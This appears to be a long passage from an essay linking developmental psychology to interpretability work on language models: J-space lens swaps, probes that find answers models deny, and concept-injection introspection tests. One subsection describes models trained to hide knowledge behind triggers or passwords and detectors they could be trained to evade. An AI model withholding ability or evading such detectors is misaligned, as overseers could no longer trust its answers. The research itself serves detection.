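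### Naming a language and writing in it

Gurnee and colleagues used more varied tasks in an experiment with eight short passages, each in a language that was obvious but never named. They swapped the lens vector for that language with the vector for another one at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped in French:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
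|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage. If the model had judged the passage by the swapped value, it should have taken the surrounding text for French and found nothing odd. Across the eight passages, the model's answers followed the swap on essentially every trial when it named the language or drew inferences from it. The swap hardly changed how the model continued the text or whether it spotted the foreign sentence.

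The language's name appeared about equally often in the lens readouts for all four tasks, so someone reading only the lens could not have told which tasks depended on what it showed.

The swap did not change the words of the passage, so the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing on them directly. But the same words were there when it had to name the language, and it answered "French". The tasks therefore rely on different representations, although a swap elsewhere might have affected the continuation too.

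### Counting characters

A model that continues a text with lines of limited width has to track each line's length to break it in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven such passages and asked the model to continue the text, say how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number.

For one passage, the model answered "46" when asked for the count and "F", for forty-six, when asked for the count's first letter. When the researchers swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties, the answers became "65" and "S". The same swap did not affect where the model broke the line when it continued the text. No numbers appeared in the lens during that task, but they appeared at twenty positions when the researchers asked for the count, and at even more when they asked for its first letter, although the model never wrote a number in reply to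 that question. The other passages gave similar results.

This experiment most closely matches the difference between Level I and E1. The count guides one procedure without being in the J-space, but it appears there when another task requires it, in a form the model can report or use in a further step.

Redescription also requires the new representation to come from the old one, which the experiment doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. The model might count the characters again by another route when someone asks. Researchers could test this by changing the count that controls the line breaks and seeing whether the reported count changes with it. The new representation is also temporary, while a child who has redescribed her knowledge keeps the result.

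The researchers found a similar pattern for grammar, although here they read the lens without intervening. They gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for that word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Gurnee and colleagues report similar results for tense and for whether an upcoming clause is singular or plural.

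Requiring use across tasks for E1 could resolve the problem with subject-verb agreement, which the mapping seemed to put on too high a level. Under this requirement, using the subject's number to choose the right verb is not enough for E1. The subject's number in BERT stays at Level I, where psychologists would put it, unless tests show that other computations can use it too.

Linear probes and the lens can also give different results for the same text. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens readout. The reading of a linear probe for the programming language, with its J-space part removed, barely changed. Conversely, a sentence that really was in the past tense raised the reading of a similar probe for tense by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A property can therefore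 be easy to decode while its name is nearly absent from the J-space.

### How much depends on the J-space

A swap could work even if the model normally relied on something else. To compare the J-space with the rest of the activation, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activation after "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, which contained only about 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder.

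Next, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining parts did so on 5%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. Swapping the lens vectors succeeded on 88%.

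The researchers scaled all these changes to the same length. Variance is a squared length, so the remainder is normally almost four times as long as the J-space part. The results therefore show that the J-space part affects the report much more per unit of length than the remainder does, but not that it contributes twelve times as much in an ordinary run.

The result was similar for reasoning that needs an unstated intermediate step. When a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

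The "spider" vector might contain part of the answer, "8", in which case the swap could work without any reasoning step. To check, the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers directly. If that were why the "spider" swap worked, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network.

In another test, on 90 questions, they started from probes for the intermediate concepts instead of lens vectors. Swapping the J-space part of the probe direction changed the answer as predicted on 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed, so most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

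The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version, which covered the most layers, reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and judge whether a sentence was acceptable English. Its translations, summaries, analogies and answers to open trivia questions became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

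Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the written steps replacing those the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

In another experiment, the researchers adapted a test that psychologists use to separate conscious from unconscious knowledge, in which people must avoid the answer that comes most easily to mind. The model read sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early J-space layers had little effect when the model had to name the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different one. The model therefore needed the early-layer representation when avoiding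 the obvious answer, but not when giving it. Removing the vector at later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

### Which tasks are automatic?

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't depend on the J-space "automatic", and suggest that the word could be defined this way for language models. The claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would then be true by definition. Karmiloff-Smith's drawing studies had the same problem.

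Some of the results do not depend on that definition. A language model gets more training in continuing text than in anything else, so one could have predicted that this task would be automatic. Other cases are harder to predict. Saying whether a passage changes language requires the model to answer an explicit question, yet this behaved like an automatic task. Ablation damaged answers to open trivia questions but not to multiple-choice ones, although both require stored facts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell in advance which tasks will need the J-space.

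They also list simple factual recall among the tasks that don't need it, but their swaps changed the model's answer about the capital of France. These findings are compatible if an ablation shows whether a task needs a representation and a swap shows whether the task can use it. The swap is the better test of E1 because E1 depends on what other processes can use.

### A lens made of words

The lens picks out directions by their effect on the words a model outputs, so the link between the J-space and verbal report is partly built in, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The J-space's link to reasoning is less built in, because the definition of the "ant" vector doesn't require it to make a model output "6".

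The lens has one vector per token, but many concepts have no single-token name. For example, "blackmail" shows up only as the fragment "black". The researchers built a second lens for longer words by averaging activations from just before the model would say them. Using this lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Neither lens shows how concepts relate to one another, and Dawlah and colleagues' probes also had trouble recovering these relations from the J-space.

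Outside researchers can't repeat the swaps on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. Anthropic has published code for the lens and helped to set up a demonstration on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Dawlah and colleagues used such models, and deleting J-space directions damaged one of them. This is some evidence that these directions matter outside Claude, but it doesn't show whether one swap redirects many tasks. The most useful replication would repeat the language and line-length experiments on open-weight models, with many more passages than the original eight and eleven.

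### Available or conscious?

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea for their experiments from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work largely in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Dehaene and Naccache, two leading proponents of the theory, commented on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They conclude that the J-space makes information globally available, which is one of the two properties they require of a conscious machine. They see only preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring.

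Their commentary is not an independent check, because they wrote it while exchanging drafts and ideas with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the study, and some of the experiments they cite came from their suggestions, including the one about avoiding "France".

They also describe important differences between the J-space and the brain. Loops of activity sustain the human workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. The J-space also seems to hold more than human working memory, with about 25 active lens vectors compared with most estimates of around three or four items, though several vectors can belong to one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two at any single layer.

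For the psychological levels, there is a more basic disagreement about whether information can be globally available without being conscious. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it globally available. They add that the brain's workspace sends information to the processes that produce speech, which is why people can report what they are conscious of. For Karmiloff-Smith, information becomes available to other processes at E1, before it becomes conscious. If Dehaene and Naccache are right and E1 includes global availability, E2 adds nothing, because information at E1 is already conscious. The six-year-old who puts every block down at its midpoint but can't say why is then a problem for their view, unless her idea is available to fewer processes than Karmiloff-Smith supposed.

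The swaps show which computations can use a representation, but not whether the model is conscious of it, so they can't settle which of these views is right. Rosenthal's theory would require separate evidence that the model represents itself as being in the state.

### Looking for E1 without words

Every lens vector points towards a word the model could say, so whatever the lens finds is a candidate for report. Swaps can show that this content has many uses. But Karmiloff-Smith's E1 also includes ideas that a child can use in many ways but cannot state, and a method that starts from words would probably miss their counterparts in a network. Tests that use the lens can help separate Level I from the explicit levels, but they are poorly suited to separating E1 from E3.

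To find E1 without reportability, a researcher would have to start from a representation identified in another way, such as by probing. She would then remove its J-space part, hold the J-space coordinates fixed so that later layers can't restore it, and swap what remains across many tasks. If several tasks changed as predicted while the model's reports stayed the same, the content would be at E1 but not at E3.

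Gurnee and colleagues came close to this in their test with 90 questions. Swapping the remainder while holding the J-space coordinates fixed changed 6% of the answers, which suggests that the model made very little use of the intermediate concepts outside the J-space. But those concepts had familiar names, such as China, so they are the least likely to remain in a nonverbal format.

Gurnee and colleagues' language experiment contains a better candidate for E1 without report. Continuing a Spanish passage and detecting a French sentence in it both require information about the language, and neither changed with the swap in the J-space. They did not test whether the two tasks share a representation. If they do, changing that representation should affect both tasks while the model still names the language correctly, and this would be a clear case of E1 without report. If each task has its own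 representation, both are at Level I.

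## When a probe finds what the model denies

A probe sometimes recovers the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one. People deny things they have registered for several reasons, and a model might too. One possibility is that the model may be like a blindsight patient, who says he sees nothing but guesses shapes correctly. On the mapping, its knowledge would then be at E1 without having reached E3.

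### Direct and indirect tests

In a direct test, the experimenter asks about the fact in question, as in "Which word did I just flash?" In an indirect test, the experimenter asks about something else and checks whether that fact influences the answer. Suppose an experimenter flashes "butter" too briefly for a woman to notice, then asks her to name a dairy product. The flash makes her more likely to say "butter", even though she can't say which word appeared or whether one appeared at all.

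*A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge* (Dienes and Perner, 1998; preprint of their 1999 paper) explains this by the lowest step of its hierarchy. The flash leaves her with a representation of a property, "butter", but not of an event that had this property. The property is enough to bring "butter" to mind when she searches for a dairy product. The direct question is about an event, and she has no representation of one, so she honestly answers that she saw nothing.

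Permission to guess improves her performance on the direct test because it lets her treat the test as indirect and say whatever comes to mind first. Dienes and Perner point out that this mattered in blindsight research. One group got more convincing results than an earlier group after telling the patient that he would not be able to see the light but should guess where it was and point to it.

The wording of a direct question also matters. "What was the word on the screen?" presupposes that there was a word and asks about its properties, so the bare representation "butter" can supply an answer. "Did a word appear?" asks whether an event took place, which that representation does not specify. The psychologist Anthony Marcel reported that people could judge what a flashed word resembled in meaning even when it appeared too briefly for them to tell whether there had been a word. Later studies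 only partly replicated this, and Dienes and Perner suggest this may be partly because those studies used the first kind of question.

Psychologists also distinguish two thresholds in experiments where a patterned mask follows a word. The shorter the interval between the word and the mask, the harder the word is to see. At the objective threshold, people perform at chance on a direct test. Below the subjective threshold, they are no longer aware that they know what they saw. Cheesman and Merikle, who introduced the distinction in 1984, found that people at the subjective threshold still chose the right word 66% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

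In *When knowledge is unconscious because of conscious knowledge and vice versa*, Dienes and Perner apply the subjective threshold to artificial grammars. People memorise strings of letters, learn afterwards that the strings followed complex rules, and then sort new strings by whether they fit the rules. They do better than chance even when they claim to be guessing. Dienes and Perner conclude that people in this position know whether a string is grammatical without representing this as something they know. Even if people's confidence matched their accuracy perfectly, that would not settle whether they know the rules consciously.

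Whittlesea and Dorken (1997), in *Implicit learning*, object that the subjective threshold separates two uses of knowledge, not two forms of it. On this view, people who sort strings well while saying they are guessing use the same knowledge to sort the strings and to judge their own confidence, but it helps them more with the sorting.

Direct and indirect psychological tests both measure something a person does. A probe fits neither category because it can detect information that never affects what the model does. The model's output scores are closer to an indirect test, because they are part of its behaviour and can reveal a preference that its answer doesn't show.

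### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared all three measures on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 0.6 billion weights. For each item, the model read some premises and a candidate conclusion, and had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed deductively. The 600 arguments used 30 logical structures, with 20 topics each. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differed by a single edit. In 527 of the foils, the edit added or removed a negation.

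The model answered YES to all 1,200 items, so it was right exactly half the time. It also answered YES to 503 more foils, which the researchers generated by fixed rules.

They then trained linear probes on 29 of the structures and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The AUROC, here the chance that a probe scored a true conclusion above a foil, was 0.964. With an ordinary threshold, the probe classified 89.8% of the items correctly.

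The logit margin, $\ell_{\text{YES}} - \ell_{\text{NO}}$, requires no probe or training. Its AUROC was 0.887, so the model usually favoured YES more strongly for true conclusions than for foils. But the model chooses YES whenever the margin is positive, and the margin was positive on every item, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so it answered YES to all of them, including the foils.

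Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0% by changing only the threshold. They replaced zero with a value fitted on 29 structures, about 2.93, and tested it on the remaining structure. They got the same accuracy by using the median margin as the threshold, which requires knowing that half the conclusions are true but not which ones.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. The mean margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.4%, while the margin's AUROC barely changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). When the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%. No threshold could have achieved that, so the reasoning probably added computation.

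The constant YES does not seem to originate in the later stage of training, in which developers reward models for answers that people like, because the version of the model from before that stage already had a mean margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The wording of the prompt has a large effect. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell steadily as the mean margin moved away from zero in either direction (rank correlation −0.93), while how well the margin ranked conclusions varied much less.

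### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse yes-or-no judgements. The theory separates an observer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell two kinds of case apart, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she requires before she says yes. Changing the criterion alone can therefore change many of her answers.

Suppose that the margins for true conclusions and for foils both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. With equal numbers of true conclusions and foils, the best criterion lies midway between the means, and

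$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the AUROC compares two margins, and the difference between two independent values varies more than either value does.

An AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to $d'/\sqrt{2} = 1.21$, so $d'$ is about 1.71, close to the separation of 1.72 that Villuri and colleagues measured directly. Half of 1.71 is 0.86, and $\Phi(0.86)$ is about 0.80, so the theory predicts about 80% accuracy with a well-placed threshold, close to the 81.0% they obtained.

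| Criterion | True conclusions judged YES | Foils judged YES | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own (observed) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Midway between the means (predicted) | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The sensitivity is the same in both rows. Moving the threshold added no information about which conclusions were valid, so the extra 31 points of accuracy came from a distinction already present in the model's output scores. The model therefore accepted every foil mostly because of its response criterion, not because the knowledge was inaccessible. The same may be true in concept injection experiments, where a model can answer "no" even though its logits have shifted towards "yes".

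A person who says she saw nothing may also be applying a strict criterion, and permission to guess would help by relaxing it. Dienes and Perner instead think she has no representation of the event at all. Better performance when guessing fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is correct.

### Where an answer can get lost

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

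- **Misplaced threshold.** The margin ranks the items well, but nearly all the margins are on one side of zero. Moving the threshold repairs the answers.
- **Content the readout misses.** A probe ranks the items well, but the margin doesn't. No threshold helps, because the information hasn't reached the scores for YES and NO.
- **Absence.** Neither the probe nor the margin ranks the items well.

The 0.6B model's errors come mainly from a misplaced threshold, but its readout also misses some information, since the probe's AUROC is 0.076 higher than the margin's. This difference shrinks to 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. Both larger models also have well-placed thresholds, and the 4B model answered 93.2% of the items correctly. The 8B model answered only 84.8% correctly because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing only its scores for those two words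 gives an accuracy of 94.3%.

Part of the probe's success had little to do with logic. A probe reached 0.962 with the correct premises, but it still reached 0.828 with premises from another argument and 0.817 with none. Evidently a false conclusion can sound less plausible than a true one even out of context, especially if it contains a negation. The evidence that the probe detected logical relations is better for false conclusions that used the same words as the true one but swapped two participants' roles. For these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

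A maze task removed the plausibility cue. Each text described an ant that started at the origin of a grid and made a series of moves, and the candidate conclusion gave its final position. Each foil was the true final position from another item, so no position was more plausible than any other, and a probe that saw only the candidate scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time.

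| Number of moves | Margin (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.587 | 0.704 |

For the longer paths, the probe found hardly anything, as expected if the model couldn't work out where the ant ended up. But this shows only that the answer was not linearly decodable. For the shorter paths, the probe could decode the answer from the activations moderately well, but the output scores mostly didn't reflect it. The shorter paths are therefore a better example than the logic items of content that the readout misses.

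Villuri and colleagues used only synthetic problems in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also did not intervene on the activations, so it is unknown whether the model uses the part of the verdict that only the probe can detect.

### Answers the model never gives

Other researchers have found larger gaps between probes and outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights roughly 1,700 factual questions each, on who is married to whom, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it.

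They define a model's knowledge relative to a way of scoring answers. If $A$ is the set of correct answers to a question, $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones and $S$ the score, the degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, b) \text{ with } S(a) > S(b)}{|A| \times |B|}, \qquad a \in A,\; b \in B$$

A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can use activations. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. Their internal score came from a linear probe. They call knowledge hidden if an internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external one.

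One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine, the B58. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", are correct, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of generating an answer orders three of these pairs correctly, P(True) orders five and the probe orders all eight. The probe's highest score was 0.465, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would have rejected all six answers. This does not affect $K$, which depends only on the order of the answers. For the same reason, a uniform bias like the one behind the constant YES could not have produced the gap.

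The probe beat every external score for every model and every kind of question. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than the best external score's (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so these models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

In 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct one a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. In practice, the probe could only choose among answers the model had produced. Choosing the one it scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

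The word "hidden" is somewhat too strong for these results. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three. The probe was also trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores were not trained. The researchers guarded against some shortcuts by keeping the test facts out of the training set. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, using wrong answers the model had generated, so that the probe would learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones and not just which questions were easy. The probe might still have learned what correct answers to such questions tend to look like, and a probe given only the text would help to measure that. The ranking also does not show that the model uses the information.

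Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had earlier let models answer in whole sentences and probed their activations at the words that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, their probe detected errors by one Mistral model with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on logits. Using the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question, mainly those where the model showed no preference for the correct answer.

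When a probe trained on one task was tested on a different kind of task, it rarely did better than the logits alone. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to particular skills. If that is right, models have no single piece of knowledge, "this answer is true", that is available across all tasks.

Villuri and colleagues raise a further doubt about experiments in which models write freely. A probe may be detecting errors that are visible in the text, which would not show that the model has hidden knowledge. When they asked models to write conclusions, wrong answers were often fragments and so were easy to recognize. For the 4B model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe reached 0.818. They didn't test this on Orgad and colleagues' data, and it seems a smaller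 problem for Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, where the answers are short names.

### Withholding an answer and lacking one

A model can also give wrong answers because someone has told or trained it to. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to distinguish this from ignorance with the Concealed Information Test, a method from criminal investigations. An investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and measures whether the suspect responds more strongly to it.

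Dingeto's version uses multiple-choice questions. The method starts with questions that the model answers correctly when nothing gives it a reason to hide what it knows. For each one, it subtracts the average activation at the wrong options from the activation at the correct option. The average of these differences is a direction $w$:

$$w = \text{mean over questions of } \left(h_{\text{correct}} - \bar{h}_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

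On a new question, the method chooses the option whose activation extends furthest along $w$.

Dingeto instructed eight models to answer against what they knew. The method recovered the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model. On questions the models couldn't answer, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, where guessing would give 0.25. It reached 0.85 on a model trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a trigger, and 0.93 on one that other researchers had trained to show its ability only after a password. In one Gemma model, however, unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge) cut accuracy from 0.85 to 0.39, about the same as for questions the model had never been able to answer (0.35).

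A probe might succeed here by detecting which wrong answer the model is about to give. When there are only two options, the other one must be correct, and a simple probe of this kind scored 0.985. Dingeto therefore trained on honest answers and tested on concealed ones. The simple probe then performed at chance, but contrasting several options still worked.

An intervention provided some evidence that the Gemma model uses the direction $w$ to choose its answers. Adding $w$ to the activation at a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The effect is modest, and Dingeto could not establish that the model needs $w$ to answer.

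Withholding is also easier to recognise from the averages than in a single case. For the model with the trigger, a detector based on the method separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of only 0.718. The detector can't distinguish knowledge that training has erased from knowledge the model never had, and a model can be trained to evade it. A negative result after unlearning doesn't prove that the weights have lost the information, because other researchers have restored supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little further training.

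### Five explanations of a denial

When a probe succeeds and the model's answer is wrong, at least five explanations are possible, and more than one can apply at once.

| Explanation | Observation that supports it | Psychological level |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The margin ranks items well, and one new threshold repairs the answers to new items | Neither Level I nor E1 in particular, since the content already affects the answer scores |
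| No route to report | The margin stays near chance however one asks, but changing the content alters some other output | Level I if one task uses it, E1 if many do |
| Withholding | Another instruction, a trigger or a password brings the answer back | Closest to E3, since the model can state the answer |
| Misread question | The answers are systematically reversed, or become correct under another wording | None, until the model understands the question |
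| The probe computes the answer | The probe does as well without the premises, or from the visible text alone | None, since there may be no knowledge to classify |

A misread question can show up clearly in the margin. Villuri and colleagues asked the 4B model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the margin's AUROC was 0.03, which means it ranked the items almost perfectly backwards. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix this, but swapping the two answers would. The 0.6B model had a milder form of this problem when they negated the question, which made YES the right answer for foils. Its accuracy fell to 38%, and 32 of its 40 NO answers were to foils. The children who struggled to draw a man with two heads may also have misunderstood the request.

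A liar withholds knowledge he could report, whereas a blindsight patient has implicit knowledge that he can't report. A model that answers only when given a password need not intend to deceive anyone, but like the liar it can put the answer into words, so its silence without the password doesn't make its knowledge less explicit.

Of these explanations, only the lack of a route from the content to the model's reports resembles Level I or E1, and it is the hardest to establish. A researcher has to show that the model uses the content somewhere, and that its reports still fail when the question is worded in many ways and when worked examples are given. Gekhman and colleagues' results don't show that the model uses the content. Dingeto's direction does affect the models' answers, but those models can report what they know under other conditions. The short mazes remain the most promising case,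 because the probe found a verdict that barely affected the margin.

An experiment could settle what level that verdict has reached. Researchers could change the activations along the probe's direction and give the model several tasks that depend on whether the stated position is right, such as correcting that position or giving directions back to the start from the ant's actual position. If the change affected one of these tasks but not the YES and NO scores, the verdict would resemble Level I knowledge. If it affected many of them in the predicted ways while the model still could not judge the position when asked, the verdict would be at E1. If it affected none, the probe would have found information that the model may not use.

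## Introspection experiments as tests of self-attribution

A model's hidden verdict about an ant's position would be only about the ant, even if many tasks could use it. It would therefore not reach the top two steps of Dienes and Perner's hierarchy, attitude and holder, which concern the knower.

By their definition, the attitude is explicit only if the system's internal state differs between knowing something and guessing the same thing. The holder is explicit only if the internal state differs between "I know it" and "she knows it".

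Dienes and Perner think that a person under hypnosis can do something complicated without representing the holder of the intention. For example, a hypnotist might suggest that a man leave out 4 whenever he counts. The man counts "1, 2, 3, 5, 6", overriding a strong habit, yet insists that he is doing nothing strange. On their account, he represents what he has to do, but not that he is the one who intends to do it.

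Language models present the opposite problem. They write "I know" and "I intend" fluently, whether or not any internal state corresponds to the words.

### Content, confidence and ownership

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. If it answers "Canberra", it reports a content. If it adds that it is 95% sure, it reports its attitude towards that content. If it writes "I know this, but you may not", it attributes the knowledge to itself. J-space swaps changed which sport a Claude model named, but that experiment tested only reports of content.

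There is some evidence about the second kind of report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) summarises findings that the probabilities larger models give their answers match their accuracy reasonably well when the answer options are suitably formatted. Something inside these models therefore varies with whether they are right. But a hard question may provide weak evidence for every answer, which would lower both accuracy and confidence without the model representing anything as a guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that people's confidence can also match their accuracy for this reason alone.

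A better candidate for an explicit attitude comes from work on whether a model has heard of a person or place, such as *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024). In a related case study, Lindsey and others found that the mechanism that tells known from unknown entities seems to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. The same state could then represent "known" regardless of the fact.

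That state might instead indicate only that a name is familiar, which is a property of the name. The two readings differ when the state is active for a name that the model has often seen without learning anything about who or what it refers to. The state is then wrong if its function is to indicate what the model knows, but correct if its function is to indicate familiarity. Neither reading requires the model to represent whose knowledge it is.

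### Putting a concept into a running model

Lindsey checked a model's claims about its own states with concept injection, in which the researcher puts a known concept into the model's activations and then asks the model whether it detects anything.

He got the vector for "bread" from the activation after "Tell me about bread", as in the J-space experiments, and added it to the residual stream at one layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

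$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The experimenters told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection started just before the question and continued through the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model stayed coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Another Claude model judged the replies.

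Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It succeeded less often at other strengths and layers. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one. This is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

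In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean". The model said it did not detect an injected thought, then wrote that the ocean remained calm. The injection had affected what the model wrote without changing its answer to the question. At high strengths, the model often strayed from the task. After an injection of "dust", for example, it described a faint speck of dust as if one were there. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the content was active, but the model treated it as a fact about the world and did not mark it as a thought.

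### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey sets four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet. They support different steps of the hierarchy.

| Criterion | What it requires | Step it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | None by itself |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different description | Property |
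| Internality | The state affects the description without going through the model's earlier output | None, but it excludes one kind of inference |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers "a thought about bread", and is not merely disposed to say "bread" | Attitude |

An accurate self-description isn't enough to show introspection, because a model can truthfully describe itself as a transformer after learning the sentence in training. Grounding also requires the description to depend causally on the state it describes, which excludes such cases. Concept injection tests this directly, since the researcher changes the model's internal state and checks whether the description changes.

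Internality resembles Rosenthal's condition that a higher-order thought must appear unmediated. A model that infers from its own odd output that someone has tampered with it is much like the woman who infers that she must have seen "butter".

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. If a researcher injects the concept "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" out of habit and then complete the sentence with whatever word is most active. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. A disposition to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes", so a model that answers "yes" must have registered something about its state. He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that he hasn't identified the metacognitive representation itself.

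None of the criteria requires the model to represent the holder of the thought. The question about injected thoughts concerns only one thinker, just as the simplest naming game involves only one animal, so a model can answer "yes" without representing whose thought it is.

### When "no" remains the likeliest answer

A model may contain information about an injected concept even if it never reports detecting one. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Introspection* on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking about it. Because the text of the conversation was fixed and gave no clue, the model could detect the injection only from stored results of the earlier computation.

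| Prompt | Probability of "yes" without injection | Probability of "yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With a document on how a model could access its earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% |

When the model was given only the question, its most likely answer was "no", with or without an injection. Signal detection theory suggests that adding the document made the model better at distinguishing injected runs from ordinary ones, not just more willing to say "yes". If we treat these probabilities as rates of "yes" answers, the separation $d'$ between the two kinds of run increases from about 0.1 to 2.2 standard deviations. Greater willingness to say "yes" would not, by itself, have changed $d'$.

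Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the network contained information about the injection that its readout missed. They read each intermediate layer as if it were the last, which did not require training a probe. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

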